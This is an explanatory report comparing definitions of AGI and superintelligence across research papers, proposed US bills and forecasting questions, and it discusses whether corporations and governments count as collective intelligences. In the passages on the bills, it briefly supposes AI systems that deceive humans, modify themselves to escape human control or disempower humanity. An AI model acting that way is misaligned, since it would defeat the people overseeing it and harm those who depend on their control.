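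Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), who include Legg and Hutter, give the most demanding of the detailed definitions in *From AGI to ASI*, a report by Google DeepMind researchers. They use the Legg-Hutter score to argue that intelligence is a continuum, with AGI, artificial superintelligence (ASI) and AIXI at successively higher points. They don't try to calculate anyone's score, and they think rough descriptions of AGI and ASI are good enough as long as the two are far apart.

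The paper defines AGI as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. It predicts that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many things, since current models are superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. An ASI has to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks of human interest. This excludes specialised systems such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. An ASI may itself be a collective of millions of copies. Because both sides of the comparison can be groups, the definition doesn't depend on where an individual AI ends and a collective begins.

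People keep improving their tools, so what they can do keeps changing. They could even match an ASI on any task by building an ASI and using it. Genewein and colleagues rule this out by limiting the humans to the technology and culture of 2010. Under their definition, an ASI reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it needs perhaps a tenth of the time or less. They compare the size of such a group to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation.

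If the group has 30,000 members, it can do 300,000 person-years of expert work, and the machine has one year to do better. It would have to do so on nearly every kind of problem, so a system that beat the group at protein chemistry but not at contract law would not qualify.

No one could run this experiment. The nearest substitute might be to compare what a field of that size achieved in a decade with what the AI could have achieved in a year from the same starting point. But an AI trained on recent books and papers would already know many of the answers. Real fields are also poorly coordinated, because rival laboratories repeat each other's work and compete for grants. The group in the definition has none of these problems, so it would be harder to beat than any real research field.

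Genewein and colleagues also considered a "human obsolescence" test, under which a system would be an ASI if working with a large group of people barely improved its performance. This test doesn't need to specify which year's technology people can use, because they may use the best tools available, including the AI itself.

They set the test aside for two reasons. It may put the bar much higher, since people assisted by AI could go on contributing something long after the AI had surpassed any group working without it. The name is also misleading because humans would, in their view, be "far from" obsolete. Even if people could add nothing to the quality of the system's thinking, they would still have to use it to produce things that people find useful and worthwhile. For example, doctors might have nothing to teach such a system about medicine, but patients would still have to decide which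 treatments they wanted.

That leaves a wide gap between the report's AGI, at the level of a median person, and its ASI. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence too. They saw no need for finer distinctions because they were studying the path from AGI to ASI. But lawmakers need such distinctions, since many of the systems that worry them would fall between the two.

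### Definitions in American bills

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) in September 2026. Unlike Executive Order 14434, the bill uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that surpasses people. The House version is before the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

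The sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as AI that either exceeds "human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains" or is capable enough to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. The bill would ban developing or deploying such systems, and people who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

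The first test is far lower than any of the researchers' definitions. It requires the AI to exceed human performance by any margin in "most" domains, rather than virtually all. The press release doesn't specify which humans. If the comparison is with the average person, the ban would begin just above what Genewein and colleagues call AGI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an undated summary by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, sets an even lower threshold. Its definition would include human-level AI, because it covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, as well as any that someone could easily modify to do so.

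The low bar may be deliberate, because Sanders and Casar want to stop development before a system can outperform 30,000 experts. A ban that took effect only at that point would come too late for anyone who fears losing control of the system. A government's last chance to act could come when a system is only somewhat better than people at most things. But calling such a system "superintelligence" misleads companies and the public about what the law would forbid.

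A regulator applying the first test would need a list of domains and a way to measure human performance in each. The choice of list could decide the outcome, since an AI might pass on a list of a hundred desk jobs and fail on one that gave equal weight to looking after children, calming an angry customer and noticing that a colleague is unwell. The choice of which people to compare it with matters just as much. An agency could settle these questions by publishing its own tests, as agencies often do when a statute is general. It would need to be careful, because American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it prohibits.

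No one can try out the test of whether an AI could disempower humanity, and the result depends on the world's defences as well as the AI. A model that could shut down every power grid one year might be unable to do so the next, after operators had fixed the weaknesses it relied on. The test also covers systems that no researcher would call superintelligent. For example, a program that could design an unstoppable disease but do nothing else might qualify.

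Much of the day-to-day regulation would rest on things that are easier to check. According to The Standard, the House bill generally defines an "advanced" AI system as one trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, and it would pause work on such systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. Developers can calculate the number of operations from how many chips they used and for how long. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* reports that developers would also need a federal charter and would have to let regulators see all their systems and facilities and speak to their staff.

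A count of operations is only a rough guide to ability, and it becomes less reliable as training methods improve. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold each year. At that rate, if a model takes 10²⁵ operations to train today, a model with the same performance would need about 4 × 10²³ in three years, well below the threshold. To account for this, the bill has the head of the new department adjust the threshold annually.

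Casar also drew attention to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists these as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. A laboratory can test for each of these in a way that it cannot test for the ability to disempower humanity. They would still need careful definitions, because a literal reading would cover systems that few people would regard as a step towards superintelligence, such as an AI that bluffs at poker or the many programs that update their own settings.

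Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) in 2025. According to LegisLetter's summary, *S. 2938*, the bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can run for long periods without human direction, is at least as capable as people in most cognitive domains, and may be able to alter itself to escape human control. If a system has to meet all three conditions, as the summary suggests, a model that only answered questions would not qualify, however capable it was. The definition is narrower than the Sanders-Casar definition in that respect, but broader in that AI only has to match human cognition.

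The 2025 bill also uses the term for a less drastic purpose. It would set up a federal programme to test advanced AI systems, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Congress Docket. One of the programme's tasks, according to the text on congress.wiki, is to help Congress determine the potential for AI systems to reach superintelligence. Officials could do this with an approximate definition and explain their doubts in a report, whereas a prosecutor seeking a 20-year sentence would need a precise one.

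Neither proposal is close to becoming law. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the ban as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original supporter of the ban, wants the Democrats to put it at the top of their agenda from the first day. Sponsors who reintroduce a bill can change its wording, including its definition of superintelligence.

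### Five cases

The table applies the definitions to a chess engine, an average human mind running a thousand times faster, a large company, an AI that proves new theorems but fails at routine work, and a million cooperating copies of an expert-level model. It groups the *Statement on Superintelligence* with the other definitions that compare the machine with individuals.

| Case | Bostrom | Morris and colleagues; the 2025 Statement; Yudkowsky and Soares | Genewein and colleagues | Sanders-Casar press release |
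|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | No | No | No | No |
| Average mind, 1,000 times faster | Yes, by speed | Unclear | No | Probably |
| Large company | No | No | No | No |
| Theorem prover that fails at routine work | No | No | No | Only if it could disempower humanity |
| A million cooperating expert-level copies | Yes, if they work together well | Probably, if they count as one system | Possibly | Yes, and a single copy might be enough |

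The chess engine does not qualify because it can do only one thing. Bostrom's collective form must vastly outperform every existing cognitive system, which a large company cannot do because it is one of those systems. Most of the other definitions apply only to AI, and Genewein and colleagues use groups of about this size as the standard to beat.

Definitions of superintelligence disagree about a mind of average ability that runs very fast, because extra time helps with some tasks more than others. An ordinary accountant who had a thousand years to think for every year that passed outside could prepare the accounts of a whole city in a morning. She could also study physics for several lifetimes, though she would forget much of it, and nobody knows whether she would ever have thought of general relativity. She easily meets Bostrom's description of a speed superintelligence, which only has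 to do what a human mind can do, much faster. She would outperform every human on almost any timed test, but might lose to the best mathematicians if there were no time limit.

She falls well short of DeepMind's standard. Even if she never slept, she could fit only nearly 5,000 working years into the one year available, while 30,000 experts working for ten years each would have 300,000. She would also have to outperform the experts, though she is no cleverer than average.

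The theorem prover resembles systems that already exist. Genewein and colleagues cite hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI generated with AI in a single batch, many with computer-checkable proofs. A mathematician might reasonably call a system that does this superhuman. But if the same system loses track of a simple spreadsheet or books a meeting for the wrong day, it has a jagged profile and fails every definition that requires general ability.

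The million copies come closest to DeepMind's bar. If each works around the clock at human speed, together they can do about 8.8 billion hours of work a year. A group of 30,000 people working 1,800 hours a year would do 540 million hours in ten years, about a sixteenth as much. The copies also have the advantage of technology developed after 2010. But they may lack variety. Copies of one model could all make the same mistake, in which case most of the extra hours would go into repeating it. The human experts had different teachers and hold different opinions, so one may notice what another has missed.

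Much also depends on whether the copies count as one system. Genewein and colleagues allow an ASI to consist of millions of instances, and Bostrom's collective form also lets many copies count together. Under a definition that applies to one copy at a time, the model is only an expert, even if a million copies together can do more than any research field. Under the Sanders-Casar wording, the number of copies may not matter, because a single model at expert level in most fields already exceeds what most people can do.

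## How forecasters turn the terms into questions with dates

Forecasters who want a date for AGI or superintelligence have to write down in advance what would count as its arrival. They call these conditions resolution criteria. The criteria let a forecasting website close a question and score the people who answered it without an argument about what "general" or "intelligent" meant. A prediction without them is hard to check. For example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research had to make that prediction more precise before arguing, in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, that it would probably fail.

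Small differences in the criteria can change a forecast by decades. An AI that drafts contracts better than most lawyers might arrive long before one that can also install a boiler, and longer still before one that installs boilers for less than a plumber charges. A newspaper could call any of them "human-level AI". Forecasters usually report a median, the date by which they think the event is 50% likely to have happened. The best-known medians for some version of human-level AI range from 2028 to 2116.

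### Three questions on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from its users into a community median. Its two main questions about AGI both require a single unified software system, so a developer can't pass by bundling several specialised programs together. The easier one, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), consists of tasks that a typical college-educated person could easily do. The system must:

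- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges try to tell people from programs in typed conversation;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admissions exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
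- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), uses tasks that at least some humans can do. One is a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, with judges who try to identify the machine. The system must also assemble a detailed model car when connected to suitable robotic hardware, average 90% on a large set of exam questions from many subjects, and solve 90% of a set of programming problems at job-interview level.

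In August 2025, the median forecast was 19 April 2027 for weakly general AI and July 2032 for the first general AI system. By 26 July 2026, the medians were 23 August 2028 and October 2032. The date for the easier milestone had moved back 16 months during a year of rapid progress in AI, probably because nobody had shown one system meeting all four conditions and forecasters push the date back as time passes without a demonstration. One trader in *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a market on the play-money prediction site Manifold, bet against it because of Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a unified system.

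The site has no equally prominent question on the date of superintelligence. casens (2021), in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, asked how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligent AI would appear. The question counts an AI as superintelligent if it can at least match the best humans in the relevant field at any task humans could do in 2021. This includes physical tasks such as professional sport, though the AI may design robots to do them and has up to a week to learn each one. Unlike Bostrom's definition, this one does not require the AI to outperform the best humans.

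In late October 2025, the median forecast from 332 forecasters was 32.6 months, but there was wide disagreement or uncertainty. A few months earlier, when the median was about 30 months, the middle half of the Metaculus distribution ran from 8 months to ten years, with a 12% chance of more than 50 years. A similar Metaculus question about a "superintelligent oracle", a system that answers questions, had a median of 21.2 months.

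These forecasts do not fit together well. Adding 30 months to the median date forecast in August 2025 for weakly general AI gives October 2029 for superintelligence, nearly three years before the median for the "first general AI system". Superintelligence should not come first, because an AI that could match the best humans at everything could also put together the model car that the general AI question requires. Part of the conflict may be statistical, since medians do not simply add up when some forecasters expect very long delays. The groups also differ, as about 1,700 people had forecast each of the two dates and only 320 had forecast the interval. These are reasons for caution about any date for superintelligence obtained by adding the medians.

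### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys researchers about the future of AI, has used two milestones that mean nearly the same thing. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defined high-level machine intelligence as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asked respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". AI Impacts defines the second milestone, full automation of labour, as the point when, for any occupation, "machines could be built to carry out the task better and ..." than people.

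An occupation is made up of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every occupation too, so full automation ought to come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Researchers who took the 2023 survey gave very different dates. Their combined forecasts, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, were as follows:

| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% chance in the 2022 survey |
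|---|---|---|---|
| Machines outperform humans at every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation can be fully automated | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The gap at the 50% level is 69 years. Different respondents answered the two questions. Before answering, those asked about occupations gave dates for particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last that machines could take over. Thinking about specific jobs, such as surgeon or priest, may have brought to mind difficulties that the phrase "every task" did not.

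AI Impacts also asked some people for the probability of a milestone by a given year and others for the year by which it would reach a given probability, and the two groups' answers differed. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites these "huge framing effects" as a sign that most experts had not thought much about when AGI would arrive.

The framing effect is so large that 2047 and 2116 are best quoted together as the opinion of AI researchers. The direction of change is more reliable, because both dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, the first by 13 years and the second by 48. The answers are also three years old. Respondents gave at least even odds by 2028 to milestones including building a payment-processing website, which is now ordinary work for a coding agent.

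### A panel of experts and a limit on cost

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, runs a regular panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the industry. It also questions superforecasters, who have done unusually well in past forecasting contests. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the institute's survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026, which used a demanding definition of AGI. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, as measured by human performance in 2025, in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each job, and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

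The question resolves when more than half of the panel agrees that such an AI exists, without an examiner testing a system against these conditions. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it does happen by then, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. On the same condition, the superforecasters' median was 2047.

Quoting "AGI by 2050" without the condition overstates the experts' confidence. If the condition has an 80% chance of holding, the conditional probability must reach 62.5% for the overall probability to reach 50%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so a person who held all of these views would have an unconditional median of about 2057. This is approximate because the figures are medians of many people's answers.

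Panellists in the same survey also answered a question closer to the idea of transformative AI. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8, for technologies of the century, includes electricity, while level 9 includes agriculture and level 10 the rise of humans. On average, experts gave AI a 24% chance of reaching level 9 and an 11% chance of reaching level 10, so a 35% chance of mattering at least as much as agriculture. Yet their median answers on AGI imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. An average and a combination of medians are not strictly comparable, but the figures suggest that some experts expect a transformation before AI meets the panel's definition of AGI.

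The panel may have been too cautious about short-term progress. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimates the length of software task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human. The median expert predicted that the best model would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This is some reason to suspect that the experts' longer-term forecasts are also too cautious, though software tasks are a small part of their definition of AGI.

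### From automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, has largely abandoned the term AGI in favour of a ladder of milestones. Its members expect AI to take over the work of AI research first and other intellectual work later. The milestones, with the abbreviations the group uses, are:

- **Automated coder (AC):** can replace all the programmers at a company trying to build AGI. Such a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
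- **Superhuman AI researcher (SAR):** can fully automate AI research, including the choice of experiments, at the level of the company's best researcher.
- **Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR):** exceeds the company's best researcher by twice as much as that person exceeds its median researcher.
- **Top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI):** matches or outperforms the leading human experts in almost every kind of intellectual work.
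- **Artificial superintelligence (ASI):** is ahead of the best humans, in almost every kind of intellectual work, by a gap "2x greater than the gap between the best humans and the median professional".

A footnote gives an equation in which "2x greater" means twice as large, though the phrase could also be read as three times as large. The gaps are measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely results spread around the average. Suppose the best human at a task is one in a million. If ability follows a normal distribution, that person is about 4.75 standard deviations above the median. An ASI would have to be another 9.5 above the best human, or about 14.3 above the median. About one person in 5 × 10⁴⁵ would be that good.

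Earth's population is far too small for such a comparison, so AI Futures Project suggests imagining people drawn from parallel Earths. The "median professional" is also hypothetical, and means the median performance if everyone who took the SAT had trained professionally for the task. This definition keeps the bar from depending on how many people happen to enter a profession and how good they are.

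This definition puts a number on "greatly exceeds", which Bostrom did not. But no one could directly measure whether an AI meets it, because nobody knows whether human ability follows a normal distribution that far from the median, and many kinds of work have no agreed scale. The definition also compares the AI with individual people, whereas Genewein and colleagues' ASI has to beat tens of thousands of experts working together. A system could therefore meet one standard without meeting the other.

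For its forecasts, the group defines the last two milestones more practically. A TED-AI could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States if it appeared today with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. An ASI could do the same jobs at the higher level. The group first estimates progress in AI research, then translates it "very roughly" into general ability, so its dates for ASI rest on weaker evidence than its dates for an automated coder.

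The forecasts have moved repeatedly. Between December 2025 and April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The largest change came on 10 November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 and gave a 35–65% chance of a TED-AI arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

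Their main evidence was a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

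Several simpler methods also gave 2027 or 2028. One extrapolated the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, and another used Anthropic's figures on how much of the company's research AI had automated. These methods rely partly on the same company's reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their sources were independent. METR also considered any speed-up in overall progress from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. Lifland and colleagues warned that they had published quickly and might have made errors.

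The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), thought the AI Futures Project was right to move its dates earlier but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He uses "superintelligence" for a system that can fully automate AI research, while the group reserves the word for something far more capable.

In the group's model, the time from automated coder to ASI depends heavily on how fast research taste improves. With Kokotajlo's settings, it is one year. Lifland explained in a comment for the AI Futures Project that changing only the rate of improvement in research taste to his own estimate makes it 1.75 years.

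### One invented future

Suppose a laboratory steadily improves a family of AI models through the 2030s, but robots improve much more slowly. The table shows when each milestone would arrive in this invented future.

| Year | Milestone reached | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Automated coder | The laboratory no longer needs human programmers. |
| 2030 | Superhuman AI researcher | The model chooses experiments as well as the laboratory's best scientist. |
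| 2031 | SIAR and TED-AI | A new model far surpasses that scientist and matches top experts in almost every other field, at ten times the cost of human labour. |
| 2032 | Metaculus: weakly general AI | A university retrains a model without old SAT papers and lets it play Montezuma's Revenge. |
| 2034 | Forecasting Research Institute: AGI | The cost has fallen below five times that of human labour, and most of the panel agrees that AGI exists. |
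| 2035 | Metaculus: first general AI system | A robot controlled by the model assembles the car. |
| 2037 | AI Futures Project: ASI | The model's lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional. |
| 2048 | AI Impacts: both milestones | Machines do the last manual jobs better and more cheaply than people. |
| 2050 | Metaculus: superintelligent AI | Robots finally match the best human athletes. |

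In this future, "weakly general" AI arrives a year after AI that matches the top experts, because the earlier model had been trained on too many SAT papers and no one had tested a model that hadn't. The interval question on Metaculus resolves at 18 years, although AI Futures' ASI arrives only five years after weakly general AI. If the world economy grew by 8% a year throughout, it would never reach Davidson's threshold for explosive growth.

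Someone who foresaw all of this perfectly would give nine different dates, some almost two decades apart, but the same date, 2048, for both of AI Impacts' milestones. The gap between 2034 and 2048 reflects a real difference in what the AI can do. In the survey, the gap between 2047 and 2116 is mostly due to how people respond to the wording.

### Hidden conditions

A forecast can assume that some obstacle will not arise. AI Impacts' respondents assumed that science would continue without disruption. The AI Futures Project left its assumption unclear until August 2026. It then acknowledged that its documentation implied its forecasts allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, while some of the forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. Since then, its forecasts have described what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible.

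That assumption makes a large difference if a slowdown is likely. Someone might think a superhuman AI researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody intervenes, but also that there is a 30% chance of a pause that would prevent it. Their overall forecast for 2027 is then 42%. They could agree with Lifland and colleagues about the technology and still think the milestone will probably not arrive that year. Metaculus's date questions have no such condition, so their medians should already allow for pauses, wars and chip shortages.

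Conditional forecasts are also easy to misread as statements about cause and effect, a known flaw that Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* discusses. For example, forecasters might expect a superhuman AI researcher sooner in futures where governments call for a pause because alarming progress makes governments more likely to call for one, not because the call speeds up progress. A minister deciding whether to pause AI development needs to know what the pause would change, and the conditional forecast doesn't show that.

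### Criteria that lose their meaning

Criteria that work well for people can fail for machines. A person who does well on exams in dozens of subjects and solves difficult programming problems can usually learn a demanding job. An AI with uneven abilities might do the same and still be unable to run a project for a month. None of the conditions for Metaculus's "first general AI system" tests long projects or original scientific work, so a system could meet them all without being much use in a laboratory. The requirement to assemble a model car could also exclude a system that can do every remote job, if robots are still too clumsy to build the car.

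In the Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders bet on whether the system that eventually meets the Metaculus criteria will deserve to be called AGI. The market's creator worried that a rigid model could meet the criteria without being able to develop new abilities for itself. Traders gave a 76% chance that the criteria would prove too weak, but there were only seven of them, so the figure is poor evidence of wider opinion.

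The Forecasting Research Institute's question lets its expert panel decide the outcome, which avoids relying on a test that could become obsolete. But experts can change their standards as they get used to the technology. The Manifold market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 also left the decision to industry experts, and one user refused to bet because they considered such experts "biased". A fixed test is easier to trust, but it may measure the wrong thing.

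Superintelligence makes these problems worse, which helps explain why so few questions ask when it will arrive. An examiner can mark an SAT paper, but it is unclear what exam would show that a system was twice as far above the best novelist or diplomat as that person was above the median professional. Forecasters also have little incentive to be accurate. Metaculus has scheduled its interval question to resolve in 2200, when almost nobody who answered it will be alive to see the score. Forecasters therefore tend to ask about an earlier milestone, such as the automation of AI research, and estimate how quickly superintelligence would follow.

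## Governments and companies as collective intelligences

Almost all of the forecasters' milestones compare AI with individual workers or experts, but a government can call on far more people. Britain's civil service alone employs more than half a million people, and ministers can also consult universities, contractors and foreign allies.

### What a government knows and what it controls

To outthink a government, an AI would have to reach better conclusions across most of the government's work, from forecasting tax revenue to judging whether a neighbour is about to invade. It would not need the government's powers. For example, a central bank forecasts inflation and then sets an interest rate. An AI might forecast inflation better from the same figures, but lenders would still follow the bank's rate because the law puts the bank in charge of setting it.

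Governments get much of their influence from law, armed force, money and the public's belief that they have a right to rule, rather than from how well they think. A tax inspector, for example, can collect tax from a much cleverer accountant because the law gives the inspector that power. A government could therefore make worse decisions than an AI for years and remain firmly in control.

Secret information is harder to classify, because it improves a government's thinking without making anyone cleverer. An intelligence agency that intercepts a general's orders may predict an attack that a much more capable outsider misses. An AI that would outthink a government if both had the same files might therefore lose if each had only its own information. Money can also improve a government's thinking, by paying for a census, a drug trial or better advisers.

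A government can also buy AI. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, a forum post, counts an organisation's information technology as part of the organisation. That seems right, since a modern tax office could hardly function without its databases. But if the office also runs the most capable AI available, we are comparing that AI alone with the same AI working alongside the office. A simpler starting point is what people can do together using ordinary computers.

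### The claim that superintelligence already exists

Several writers argue that people have lived with powerful artificial agents for centuries. In *The Handover* (2023), the political theorist David Runciman describes modern states and corporations this way, taking the idea from Thomas Hobbes, who called the state an "artificial man" in 1651. People build states and companies, but they outlive their founders and can make commitments that no individual could. A state can borrow money for 50 years and repay it after everyone who arranged the loan has died. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* similarly describes corporations as nonhuman autonomous entities with the legal rights of humans. These claims are mainly about agency, and an agent can be powerful without being especially intelligent.

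In a 2023 essay for The Economist, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi compared large language models with markets and bureaucracies, which also process more information than any individual could understand. The economist Friedrich Hayek explained in 1945 how a market does this. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers worldwide use less tin without needing to know why the price rose. A bureaucracy sorts people into categories such as "self-employed", which lets officials handle millions of cases consistently but loses much of the detail.

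The novelist Charles Stross called corporations "slow AI" in a 2017 talk and used their history to predict how computer-based AI might develop. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025) quotes the economist Glen Weyl as saying, "Superintelligence is already all around us". He included corporations, democracies, religions and cultures. One of his examples was Kaizen, the Japanese system of continuous improvement, in which workers at every level suggest changes to how a company operates.

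Some people take the comparison as a reason to control companies much more tightly. Others are reassured about AI, because companies have made people richer without killing everyone. The writer Ted Chiang argued that Silicon Valley's fears about superintelligence were really a picture of unrestrained capitalism. The blogger Scott Alexander agreed in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018) that companies and superintelligent machines might both pursue a goal while ignoring most of what people value. But he thought this was no reason to dismiss the machines, just as the resemblance between stars and fusion power plants is no reason to think fusion power is impossible.

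Alexander's reply is sound. Whether AI could outthink a company depends on what groups gain by working together, not on whether we call the company a superintelligence.

### Breadth and depth

Groups can outperform individuals in several ways. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* (2016) gives the example of ten therapists, who can see ten times as many patients as one. A hospital can treat many more kinds of illness than any one of its doctors. A quiz team can answer a question if any member knows the answer. AI Impacts concluded from a preliminary look at the evidence that groups often beat individuals of similar average intelligence.

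Yudkowsky accepts that companies are far better than individuals at some tasks but denies that this makes them superintelligent in general. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry on Arbital, a website he helped to found, distinguishes work that many people can do in parallel from work that they can't. Boeing can design a much better airliner than any single engineer could because thousands of people can work on different parts. But if a company the size of Microsoft had entered a Go tournament in 2010, it could have done little more than pick its strongest player, who would have lost to the world champion. The entry suggests that corporate strategy is more like Go than aircraft design, and that companies are often worse at it than their own chief executives.

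Alexander had made a similar argument in a 2015 post, *Things That Are Not Superintelligences*, where he wrote that no number of ordinary eight-year-olds working together could beat a chess grandmaster. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* applies the idea to physics, arguing that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to come up with general relativity, which Einstein developed. On this view, groups can think about more things than one person can, but not more deeply.

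A reader of the AISafety.info article disagreed, suggesting that if people were organised cleverly enough, their interactions might reproduce the workings of a greater mind and so achieve depth as well. Nobody has shown how to do this in general, but simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of when it might be possible.

### What extra people can add

Suppose each of 1,000 people has one chance in 1,000 of solving a problem, independently of the others, and anyone can check whether a proposed answer is right. The chance that all of them fail is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so someone succeeds about 63% of the time. With 5,000 people, the chance of success rises above 99%. But if each person has no chance, adding people doesn't help.

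The example of the physicists therefore depends on how small a chance, if any, an average physicist had of inventing general relativity. If each had a one in 10,000 chance, the chance that at least one of 10,000 physicists would succeed is about 63%. If each had a one in a billion chance, it falls to about one in 100,000. Nobody knows the true figure, so the example illustrates an intuition but doesn't prove a limit.

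Large groups can also solve a deep problem by dividing it into steps. Suppose a proof needs ten steps, one after another, and each person has one chance in 1,000 of finding any given step. Someone working alone has one chance in 10³⁰ of finding all ten. If 5,000 people all attempt each step, check their answers and share the correct one before starting the next, the group has about a 93% chance of completing the proof.

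Science often progresses like this, with long gaps between the steps. Einstein himself needed the geometry of curved spaces, which Bernhard Riemann began developing in 1854 and which his friend Marcel Grossmann brought to Einstein's attention. So the argument that groups cannot add depth is too strong for problems whose steps people can find separately and check. It is much more convincing for problems that one mind has to consider as a whole, or where nobody can tell whether a partial answer is correct. For example, a general planning a surprise attack can't test the plan by carrying out the first half.

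If a problem doesn't divide into steps, a group can still collect proposals and choose the best, but the gains diminish quickly. If the quality of proposals follows a normal distribution, the best of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, the best of 1,000 about 3.2, and the best of a million about 4.9. The group also has to recognise the best proposal. A brilliant plan from a junior official is of little use if the minister can't tell it from a bad one.

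Voting can help a group choose between proposals. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how reliable a majority would be if every voter had the same chance of being right and voted independently, a result now known as the jury theorem. If 101 voters choose between two answers and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If that 60% falls to 40%, the majority is right only about 2% of the time, so adding voters can make a majority less reliable.

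The result depends heavily on the voters being independent. If all 101 make the same errors, perhaps because they read the same newspaper, the majority is right just 60% of the time. If they copy the newspaper on half of the questions and think for themselves on the rest, the majority is right about 79% of the time. Before the financial crisis of 2008, many banks, investors and regulators relied on the same credit ratings and similar assumptions about house prices, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it appeared.

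Even with independent voters, the theorem only shows that a group can choose between two existing answers more reliably than its members can, not that it can come up with an answer none of them would have thought of.

### Kasparov against the World

Yudkowsky's Arbital entry also refers to a chess game between Garry Kasparov, then world champion, and a World team that anyone with an internet connection could join. The game began on 21 June 1999 on a Microsoft gaming website and lasted four months. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. Each side had 24 hours per move, and the World team played whichever move received the most votes.

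The team's members worked together rather than just voting separately. Microsoft appointed four young players as advisers, who published their recommendations before each vote, and members debated the position on an online forum. One adviser, the 15-year-old American Irina Krush, worked with other strong players and collected the best analysis from the forum. For most of the game, the voters chose the moves she recommended.

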